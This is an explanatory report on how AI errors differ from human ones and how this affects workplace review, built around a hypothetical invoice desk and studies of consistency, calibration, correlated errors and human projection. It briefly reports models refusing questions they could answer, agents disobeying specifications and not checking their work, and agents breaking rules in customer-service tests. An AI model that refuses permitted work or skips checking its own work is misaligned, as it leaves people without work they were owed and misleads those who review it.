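# Trust and risk when AI makes errors that staff do not recognise

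## How workplaces catch human errors, and what changes when AI takes over a task

Most organisations have some way of catching employees' mistakes before they do harm. A second person signs a payment, an editor reads a manuscript, or a supervisor looks over a new employee's files. When an AI system takes over a cognitive task, such as summarising a contract or entering an invoice, the same colleagues and supervisors usually still check the result. How often the system is wrong matters to them, and so does its error profile, which is where, when and how a worker or system tends to go wrong. For example, if two clerks each make ten errors a month, but one makes them all in the rush before the accounts close and the other makes them throughout the month, they place different demands on a supervisor.

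### Checks that fit the way people fail

Double-entry bookkeeping is probably the best-known check of this kind. Bookkeepers record every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so total debits must equal total credits. They test this with a list of account balances called the trial balance. The method suits a person who copies figures by hand. If a clerk writes 540 on one side and 450 on the other, the totals differ by 90. Bookkeepers have long known that a gap divisible by nine suggests two swapped digits, because swapping neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine.

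A trial balance catches only some errors. A British exam syllabus, AQA's *3.4 Verification of accounting records*, lists transposition, faulty addition and unequal posting among the errors that a trial balance reveals. The trial balance does not reveal a transaction that nobody entered, an amount that was wrong from the start and so is wrong on both sides, or two errors that cancel out. Software that posts both sides from a single figure cannot make an unequal posting, but if it misreads the figure, the books still balance and the trial balance does not show the error.

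Surgical teams count needles, sponges and instruments so that none stays in the patient. *Surgical counting* describes the standard procedure, in which at least two people, one in the sterile field and one outside it, count items when they enter the field and again at the end. If the counts differ, the team counts again and may take an X-ray before closing the wound. The procedure allows for one person losing track in a busy room, but even a well-designed check can miss errors. *Addressing the important error of missing surgical items in an operated patient* cites Egorova and colleagues, who found that counting detected 77.2% of the cases in which something had stayed inside and raised a false alarm in only 0.8% of the others. Because retained items are so rare, only 1.6% of the alarms, about one in 62, were real.

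Other checks deal with tiredness and habit. Casinos rotate their dealers because people slip when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. Copyeditors look for dropped words and for statements on page 40 that contradict page 3, because they know writers make these mistakes. Requiring a second signature on a payment rests on the idea that two people seldom make the same slip on the same document, provided the second person actually checks it. Managers can also act on the causes of error. The 2024 draft of GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US government's rules for its own agencies, tells managers to adjust excessive pressure on staff, since people under pressure cut corners.

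Some of these arrangements work less well than expected. Audit firms review work in layers, and Bamber and Ramsay's *Workpaper Reviews* describes the usual professional advice that senior auditors should look for mechanical errors and the managers above them for conceptual ones. Specialising in this way did not make reviewers more efficient, and earlier research had found that it made them less effective. Review also takes up more than half of an audit manager's time.

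### What supervisors know without being taught

Workplaces catch human errors partly through formal checks and partly through what supervisors know about their staff. After a year with a team, a supervisor may know that one person is careless on Fridays, another is reliable on everything except tax, and a third goes quiet when unsure. The supervisor can then check work closely where errors are likely and more quickly elsewhere.

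There is some evidence that reviewers' familiarity with the person whose work they check affects which errors they find. Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The Effects of Familiarity with the Preparer and Task Complexity*, compared auditors reviewing the work of a familiar preparer with auditors reviewing the work of an unfamiliar one. They separated errors about single items in a sample from wrong conclusions about the whole set of accounts. Reviewers who knew the preparer found more of the wrong conclusions on a complex task, but familiarity made no difference on a routine one. Reviewers who did not know the preparer redid more of the work but found no more of the item-level errors.

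The study is thirty years old and did not involve AI, so it supports only a cautious inference. A supervisor who starts reviewing an AI's output is in roughly the same position as the auditor with an unfamiliar preparer, and may redo more of the work without finding more of its errors. This disadvantage should be largest on complex work.

### The thesis of a different mistake-maker

The casino and hospital examples above come from *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, January 2025), an essay by a security technologist and a data scientist. Its argument starts from four regularities in human error. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Their mistakes cluster, so one calculus error makes another likely. They make more mistakes when tired or distracted. Their ignorance is also usually visible. For example, someone who is bad at calculus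 will often admit to not knowing the answer.

Schneier and Sanders argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, break this pattern. Their errors come at seemingly random times and are spread more evenly across subjects, and they state false claims as confidently as true ones. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A business that wants to use a model therefore needs to be sure that it will reliably handle basic concepts, such as what money is, as well as harder questions, such as what makes a product profitable.

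They conclude from this that AI makes different kinds of mistakes from people, and that much of the friction and risk in using it comes from the "weirdness" of those mistakes, not their number or severity. If they are right, an organisation could replace a worker with a system that makes mistakes less often and still find the system harder to supervise.

Schneier and Sanders accept that some AI errors resemble human ones. Models, like people answering opinion polls, respond to small changes in the wording of a question. Existing checks still apply to these errors. For the rest, Schneier and Sanders propose training models to make more human-like mistakes and inventing checks suited to the mistakes models do make. One such check, which people would not tolerate, is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers. The essay argues from examples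 and does not measure how AI errors are distributed. Its description of these errors is the part most open to challenge by evidence. If they do cluster, or if a model's expressed doubt is informative, more of the existing checks would work for AI than the essay implies.

### How much cognitive work AI now does

The question matters because many people use AI at work. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of US employees used it at least a few times a year in August 2026, 32% a few times a week or more, and 16% daily. In finance, 29% used it daily. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort.

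Generative AI assisted 6.3% of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026, by workers' own estimates in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Its use is concentrated in reading and writing. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that about 61% of the workers who read documents for technical information, or who prepare research reports, use AI to do it. Examining documents for accuracy and compliance is one of the tasks for which workers use AI much less than forecasts based on its abilities predicted. So workers have adopted AI faster for producing documents than for checking them.

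These surveys measure use, and much of that use is help with part of a job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test. AI systems attempt 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result as at least equal to a professional's. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects at the launch in October 2025 and 16.1% by the following summer (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the score of its nearest rivals in the table accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

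A client who commissioned such work would get an acceptable result about two times in five, and telling which results are acceptable can take professional skill. The Decoder describes an architecture project in which the AI model GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was flawed, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice.

### Tool, assistant and agent

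A checker's options for dealing with an error depend on the AI's role in the work. When the AI is a tool, a person does the task, uses the AI for a step such as finding a clause in a contract, and judges the result while working. When the AI is an assistant, it produces a draft or recommendation, which a person approves before it takes effect. When the AI is an agent, it takes actions itself, such as sending messages or changing records. A person then sees an error only after it has happened, unless someone has required approval for that action.

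How much say workers have over an AI system's decisions depends on the organisation as much as on the technology. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used every day. Radiologists and other physicians received suggestions and made the final call. Bankers had to explain loan decisions to customers after an automated system had made them. In the management group, some systems only made recommendations, but following them had become expected. Even when a person must approve an AI's recommendation, they can have the formal power to refuse it and seldom use that power.

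### Reliance, trust and two ways of going wrong

Reliance means acting on an AI's output. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that both are behaviours, whereas trust is a state of mind. For example, a clerk with a deadline may follow a system without trusting it.

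A person's trust in an AI is calibrated when it matches how often the AI's output is right. An AI's stated confidence can also be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea of calibrated trust to research on people who operated automated industrial systems. Trust is best calibrated separately for each task, since a lawyer may have good reason to trust a tool's summaries but not its citations.

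Researchers often measure reliance by counting how often people follow the AI, which can mislead. Someone who approves everything from a highly accurate system will nearly always be right, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classes this as mere compliance because the person is not telling good output from bad. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, instead measures both the share of correct output that a reviewer accepts and the share of errors in the work that the reviewer catches, which is the detection rate. A reviewer who approves everything accepts all the correct output but has a detection rate of zero.

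Two tendencies push people away from calibrated trust. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, which includes assuming that nothing is wrong because a fraud filter raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is abandoning a machine after seeing it err, even when it does better than the human alternative. The first leads to overreliance and the second to underreliance, and the same person can show both at different times.

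### An invoice desk

In a hypothetical company, the accounts-payable desk handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month. A clerk reads each invoice, matches it to an order, and enters the supplier, the amount and the bank details. A supervisor reviews the entries before the company pays. The clerk makes an error on 2% of invoices, or 200 a month.

The company then replaces the clerk with an AI that errs on 0.5% of invoices, or 50 a month. The AI prepares entries for approval, and the same supervisor reviews them.

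By this count, errors at the desk have fallen to a quarter of what they were. But the supervisor's checks were based on years of working beside the clerk. She knew that the clerk swapped digits late in the day, had trouble with foreign currencies, and attached a note when unsure about an invoice. She read the late entries slowly, checked every currency conversion and only glanced at most of the rest. She can't use that knowledge to locate the AI's 50 errors. If she keeps checking the same way, she will look hardest where the clerk tended to make mistakes, and the AI may not make mistakes there. The company's monthly losses will depend on how many of the 50 she misses and how large those are.

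## How AI errors differ from human errors

The supervisor at the invoice desk could learn to find the AI's 50 monthly errors if the errors followed a pattern. Schneier and Sanders doubt that they do. Human errors tend to occur at the limits of a person's knowledge, cluster together, increase with fatigue, and come with admissions of ignorance, but Schneier and Sanders find none of these four patterns in AI. Later tests of newer models address all four and only partly support their doubt.

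### Errors on work that people find easy

AI models that can solve hard mathematical problems often fail at simple tasks that people with the same ability can do, such as counting the shapes in a drawing. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six frontier models on 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting the separate regions in an image. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the puzzles and none in 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5, which scores highly on tests of reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. The human comparison group was small, but its three members averaged 96.1% and the lowest score was 94.1%.

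An AI's reliability can differ greatly between tasks that look alike to people, a pattern called jaggedness. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the difficulty of tasks for AI departs from their difficulty for people. The study tested two openly available models, one of them at three levels of effort, on 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A puzzle's success rate among people correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 with its success rate for a model, on a scale where 1 means the same order of difficulty. The models' rates correlated at 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, though part of that agreement comes from testing one model three times. A supervisor's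 sense of which cases are hard is therefore a weak guide to where an AI will fail, and relying on it is a mistake called human projection.

A small addition to an easy task can also cause an error. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without a short passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. The passage cut the share of correct answers by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Accuracy fell about as much for models that reason before answering as for models that don't. Akimitsu also had the models rate each problem's difficulty without solving it. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems they rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter they rated hardest. Part of that gap arose because the models never solved many of the hard problems even without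 the passage, so they could not do worse on them. Akimitsu did not test people, and such a passage might mislead them too.

### Clustering by topic

AI models make more errors in some subjects than in others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Average accuracy was 81% in labour law and 71% in procedural and administrative law, so a reviewer would meet about 50% more errors in the weaker areas. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) likewise ranks 62 questions by how far the responses of ten models deviated. Questions on specialist knowledge and coding dominate the quarter with the largest deviations.

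Success rates can vary much more within one subject than between subjects. On Akimitsu's economics problems, without the added passage, they ranged from 0.3% to 98.7%. A supervisor would learn something from recording errors by topic, but a topic as broad as "tax" would probably hide most of the pattern.

Human errors also cluster in time. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports that people who had just made an error in a memory test made another 71.2% of the time. For models, the figure was 56.1% in one set-up designed to imitate human memory and 94.1% in another, so a model can be less or more likely than people to follow one error with another, depending on how it is configured.

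The same work found that the errors differed in form. When people misremembered a string of digits, 55% of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 87% of the models' wrong answers in one of the set-ups. The models often reproduced the whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people seldom do. If an AI misreads bank details in this way, checking the length of the account number will catch a smaller share of its errors than of a clerk's.

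### Consistency from one run to the next

A model does not tire over a working day, so a supervisor gains nothing by reading the entries it makes late in the day more slowly. However, the same model, given the same instructions, can do a task correctly on one run and fail on the next. Even with the randomness setting at zero, small differences in how the provider's servers carry out the computation can change the outcome.

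Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this variation in AI agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service cases. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. From the results they computed twelve measures under four headings:

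- consistency, meaning similar results from identical runs
- robustness, meaning stable performance when wording, tools or formats change
- predictability, meaning stated confidence that tracks success
- safety, meaning few and mild violations of the rules

Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks, p is the share of runs on a given task that succeed, and the sum runs over all tasks. A task that always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0) contributes 1. A task that succeeds half the time contributes 0.

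Suppose two agents are both right 70% of the time. The first succeeds on each task with probability 0.7, so each task contributes (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16, and the agent scores 0.16. The second always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so each task contributes 1, and the agent scores 1. (With only five runs per task, chance would raise the first agent's measured score to about 0.33 on average.) Someone who works with the second agent can find out which tasks it fails on and keep those for people. The first agent is equally likely to fail on any task, so its tasks can't be divided this way, although running a task again may well fix an error.

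Overall reliability, which averages the first three headings, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose a good deal. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the general-assistant tasks. Newer models broke the rules much less often and handled failing tools well. Many remained sensitive to the wording of instructions, and outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues note that two sets of tasks are a narrow sample. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

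Those successors are still inconsistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts on only 9. The corresponding figures for GPT-6 Astra were 36 and 15. A user who can check several attempts and keep the best would therefore prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while one who needs a single attempt to be right would prefer GPT-6 Astra. The researchers selected the tasks for difficulty, so these numbers overstate how erratic the models would be on routine work.

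### Longer tasks and less coherent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a related question about what happens when a model fails. Does it go wrong the same way each time, or differently? They run the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model repeats the same failure on every run, and 1 means its failures have no consistent direction.

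If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and error is the squared distance from 1, both agents in the previous example have an average error of 0.30. The first agent's average result on any task is 0.7, so its bias² is 0.3² = 0.09 and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Its error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 0.7. The second agent's results never vary on a given task, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

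Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less coherent they became, meaning that a larger share of their error came from variance. Because questions that prompt longer reasoning also tend to be harder, the researchers compared runs of the same question. The longer half of the runs was markedly less coherent than the shorter half, even though accuracy was nearly the same. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were equally or less coherent, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, made most of them slightly more coherent.

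The researchers predict from this that failures of advanced AI on complex work will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their models date from 2025. Because error-incoherence is a share, a newer model can make fewer errors in total and still have a higher error-incoherence. In the programming results of Vrdoljak and colleagues, the number of steps in a run had little relation to its score within each model, which fits the finding about accuracy.

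A long task is a model's closest equivalent to a long shift, and on this evidence, failures become more unpredictable as tasks get longer. According to Schneier and Sanders, length also affects recall in some models, which remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. They compare this with human distraction, and add that training on more examples of retrieval has reduced it.

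### What a model's stated confidence is worth

In 2025 there was good evidence that AI models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% regardless of accuracy. It also cites the first results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, where the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points.

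Calibration has improved since then. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence matched their success rates noticeably better, especially for Claude models. Some of the overconfidence measured earlier was also due to errors in the test. Of the 50 airline cases in the original customer-service test, 24 contained errors, so an agent that confidently gave the right answer could be marked wrong and look overconfident. Calibration scores rose when the researchers kept only the 26 sound cases.

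Reviewers cannot identify an agent's errors from good calibration alone. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer cannot use its confidence to tell which 30% are wrong. To be useful for this, confidence must be higher on successes than on failures, a property called discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service cases but not on the general-assistant tasks, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

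The difficulty ratings that Akimitsu collected were also of limited use. Accuracy was about 67% on each of the two quarters of problems that the models rated easiest, 59% on the next, and 38% on the quarter they rated hardest. A high rating was therefore a useful warning, but the models still got about a third of the problems in the easier half wrong, so a low rating gave little assurance. The models tended to rate a problem as slightly easier when it contained the misleading passage, though this result was only marginally significant.

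According to earlier research summarised in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), models trained on human feedback tend both to refuse questions they could have answered and to answer unanswerable ones with confidence. A model's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than "I don't know" from a colleague who rarely says it.

The form of an answer also reveals little about whether it is correct. In Akimitsu's experiment, when the models had to explain their answers, the misleading passage cut the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%, but the share that followed from the written reasoning barely changed, from 86% to 85%. In the Colombian test, the models whose written answers were most relevant to the question tended to be less correct, and only about half of the legal rules that models cited were the right ones. Manrique and colleagues ran their models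 without internet access, so a legal tool that looks up its sources should do better on citations.

### Correlated errors

When one clerk misreads an invoice, colleagues usually don't make the same mistake. The biggest difference between AI and a team of clerks is probably that AI errors are more correlated. Errors are correlated when a mistake by one worker or system makes a mistake by another on the same case more likely.

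Suppose a company uses a single model to enter all its invoices, and one supplier prints the order total above the amount due. If the model enters the wrong figure, it may do the same on that supplier's next invoice, and so may every other copy of the model, in this company and elsewhere. In Akimitsu's experiment, models usually gave the same final answer on all five runs, right or wrong. When the misleading passage was present, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while the answers of models that reason by default varied more. Hägele and colleagues, by contrast, describe scattered failures. Both findings could hold if short tasks produce repeated errors and long ones produce scattered errors, though nobody has tested that directly. If that is right, errors in reading invoices would tend to repeat, because reading an invoice is a short task.

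Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another set of questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Among the 15 newer models in the Colombian test, those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored below the best single model.

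Kim and colleagues also simulated how such agreement affects hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have suited the job poorly, so part of this agreement may not be error.

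Correlations are also high for numerical judgements. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. This comparison is rough because the models are old, the human figure comes from other research, and errors on the same question are measured against the same outcome, so even two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different small models on estimation problems. At that level, 30 answers carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) concludes more generally that when AI systems judge other systems'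 work, there is a limit to how much independent evidence extra judges can add as long as their errors remain positively correlated.

Strong models do not always fail on the same cases. On the programming tasks of Vrdoljak and colleagues, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra correlated at only 0.42, and on 14 of the 100 tasks they differed by at least 40 points. All 15 models answered wrongly on only 5 of the 305 Colombian questions. When strong models miss the same multiple-choice question, though, they often choose the same wrong answer. It is unclear how much of this agreement is specific to machines. *Shared Item-Level Error* lists similar training text as a possible cause, along with features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key. A badly laid-out invoice can likewise lead two clerks to make the same mistake. The studies of multiple-choice questions did not test people,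 so they lack the most useful comparison.

### Errors that people would recognise

Many AI errors resemble human ones. LeGris and colleagues searched for short computer programs that reproduce people's and AI models' wrong answers to the ARC puzzles, starting from the program for the correct rule. They succeeded for about half of people's errors and a slightly larger share of the models'. The most common mistake in both groups was to use the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the rarest shape red, but many people coloured the rightmost one, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Such mistakes made up 45% of the human errors that the programs could reproduce and between 43% and 64% of the models'. Both groups also tended to settle on rules simpler than the correct one.

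The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. The classifiers worked on the weaker configurations but were not reliably better than chance on the two that were more accurate than people. This is the best evidence against the idea that AI makes mistakes in a wholly different way from people, although it covers only one type of puzzle and only the errors that the programs could reproduce.

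In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem changed the accuracy of both people and AI models, often on the same problems. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), people and models formed plurals of invented words. Both overused irregular endings, but the human errors were more random, since only people made typing errors or added irrelevant words.

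AI agents also fail in ways that most managers have seen in employees. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), the most frequent failures on command-line computer tasks include repeating steps, disobeying the specification and not checking the work properly. These failures dominate in both small and frontier models.

Newer models also lack some of the oddities that made earlier ones seem so unlike people. Language models used to do badly on ARC puzzles, but the most capable ones now score close to the maximum. Even one of the smaller models that LeGris and colleagues tested solved 81%, compared with about 60% for people on a first attempt. The team concludes that recent models' errors are more systematic than earlier research had found.

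### The differences that remain

LeGris and colleagues found that people and models made similar mistakes, but mostly on different puzzles, so the similarity does not help a reviewer find a model's errors. This difference in where errors occur has persisted as models have improved, and it undermines the supervisor's old checking habits more than any other difference does. The time of day, for example, no longer matters. She can replace some of these habits by recording the AI's past errors by supplier and type of invoice, which should show some clustering, and by looking closely at entries where the AI states low confidence. High stated confidence is not yet a good reason to skip an entry.

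An AI's errors can be correlated, so one error may be a sign of many others. When the clerk misread an invoice, the supervisor corrected it and moved on, but if the AI misreads one, it may misread every invoice with the same layout. The 50 errors a month could be unrelated, or they could be the same mistake on every invoice from one large supplier. The error rate is 0.5% either way, but if the errors all come from one supplier's invoices, the supervisor can find all 50 once she has found one. Until then, the company pays that supplier the wrong amount 50 times a month.

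## What staff expect of an AI before they know it

When the AI starts work, the supervisor at the invoice desk has no record of its errors, but she still has to decide which entries to read closely. She will probably expect the AI to struggle where a new clerk would. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) study the causes and effects of this habit, called human projection, in *Human Learning about AI*.

### Why failing an easy task seems so damning

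Dreyfuss and Raux start from how people judge one another. In their "ability model", each worker has a single level of ability, θ, within a field such as mathematics, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. Standardised school tests commonly use models of this kind to estimate pupils' ability.

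Suppose a manager thinks a new clerk is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong clerks get 98% of easy invoices and 60% of hard ones right, and weak clerks get 80% and 20% right. The clerk then gets an easy invoice wrong. Strong clerks do this 2% of the time and weak clerks 20%, so the chance that this clerk is strong falls from 50% to 2/(2 + 20), or 9%. A mistake on a hard invoice would have lowered it only to 40/(40 + 80), or 33%.

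This reasoning is sound for clerks. It can fail for an AI, because the manager may not know which invoices are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that she perceives as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At λ = 0 she knows which tasks are hard for the AI, and at λ = 1 she relies entirely on the human scale. If the AI fails equally often on easy and hard invoices, a mistake on an easy one is no worse a sign than a mistake on a hard one. A manager who projects will treat it as much worse.

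### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each question was for people by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but its success was unrelated to how hard the questions were for people. It got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, including the easiest, which people almost always got right.

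That model is now outdated, and the complete lack of a relationship between its success and human difficulty was partly specific to it. On the same questions, GPT-4's success fell slightly as human difficulty rose, and Google Bard's fell more clearly. Human difficulty was also a weak guide, but of some use, for the newer models that LeGris and colleagues tested.

In the first experiment, 222 participants predicted how likely a randomly chosen person was to answer each question correctly, and 911 others made the same prediction for ChatGPT. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of answering correctly, compared with 64% for a person. They gave ChatGPT a chance of about 90% on questions that people find easy and about 65% on questions that people find hard. As a result, they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

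Participants seem to have treated ChatGPT much like a person who is very good at mathematics. Expectations of ChatGPT fell only half as steeply with difficulty as expectations of people did, but expectations of people had almost the same slope as those of ChatGPT among the tenth of participants with the highest opinion of other people's mathematics. The shallower slope for ChatGPT therefore does not necessarily mean that participants projected only in part.

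Participants then saw one result on a different question and revised a prediction. As the ability model implies, failure on an easy question lowered their expectations more than failure on a hard one, and success on a hard question raised them more than success on an easy one. Difficulty mattered less for failures than for successes. The easy and hard failures were about 68 percentage points apart in human difficulty, and by the paper's regression this gap changed beliefs about ChatGPT by only about 5 points. The corresponding effect for successes was about 13 points.

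### All-or-nothing adoption

Projection also affects which tasks an organisation gives to an AI. In a second model, a firm has two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard. It knows how well its staff do each, but has to learn about the AI by using it. The firm settles on an arrangement when its beliefs best explain the results it sees and its choice is the best one given those beliefs, which economists call a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

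Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a firm that projects fully never settles on using the AI for only one kind of task. Suppose the AI does only the hard tasks and beats the staff at them. In the ability model, this can only mean that the AI has higher ability, which would also make it better at the easy tasks, so the firm hands those over too. If the AI does worse than the staff on the hard tasks, the firm infers lower ability and stops using it. Using no AI is always stable, because a firm that never tries the AI gets no evidence that could correct a low opinion of it. The model predicts that, as the technology improves, such a firm will adopt AI too late and then use it for too many tasks.

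To test the prediction, the researchers asked participants to assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI. After each choice, participants saw whether the problem was solved. Half of the problems were at grade-school level, where people succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%. The rest were at high-school level, where people succeeded 23% of the time and the AI 66%. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

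One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without any human references. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

These groups had only 59 and 58 members. In an earlier sample of 309, people also over-adopted less with the black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. Many of them had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so the researchers labelled the school levels in the second round. The researchers had also picked success rates that made over-adoption likely. Giving all 20 problems to the AI would solve 13.2 on average, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 solved with the best choice. By the end, the Morgan group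 rated the AI about level with people on the easy problems (71% and 72%), so giving it everything looked almost harmless. The black-box group rated the AI at 61% and people at 69%.

A company that gives its AI a name and a friendly manner may therefore make staff more likely to assume that, if it is good at one kind of task, it is good at another. Dreyfuss and Raux's results suggest this effect, and they cite earlier research in which humanlike features also increased trust. The black-box group's lower initial expectations explain part of the difference in over-adoption, but a difference remained after the researchers allowed for them. The researchers changed the name, logo, typing effect and wording together, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

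### Errors that no person would make

People judge an AI by human standards, which include the difficulty of the task and whether a sensible person could make the same mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux studied the second standard with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a parent's question to a stock of answers that staff have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

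The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of parents who had asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers. For example, when two parents asked which car seat to buy, Dewey told one where in the car to install a seat and the other how to choose a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person was to misunderstand the question that way.

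In the experiment, 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to conceive read three useful answers and then two useless ones from the chatbot Dewey. Half saw a more reasonable version of each mistake and half saw a less reasonable one. Confidence in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more in the group that saw the less reasonable mistakes, and trust fell 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who saw the more reasonable mistakes and 39% of those who saw the less reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used the chatbot. Because so few people used it, the choice of link is better evidence.

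Most of Dewey's answers are useful, and a bizarre mismatch between question and answer is no stronger a sign of poor quality than a plausible one. Participants who turned away from Dewey after a bizarre answer were therefore judging it in a way that would have made more sense for a person. A strange mistake can even be safer, because a parent who asks about car seats will notice an answer about baby food. Similarly, an entry at the invoice desk that names a supplier nobody has heard of may damage the AI's reputation more than a plausible wrong amount would, although staff are more likely to miss the wrong amount.

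Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. Someone who knows little about an AI needs a starting point, and human performance is a familiar one. A person who learned how the AI performs on each task separately would avoid the false inferences but need many more observations, and might put off using a helpful system in the meantime.

### When a more capable model does worse

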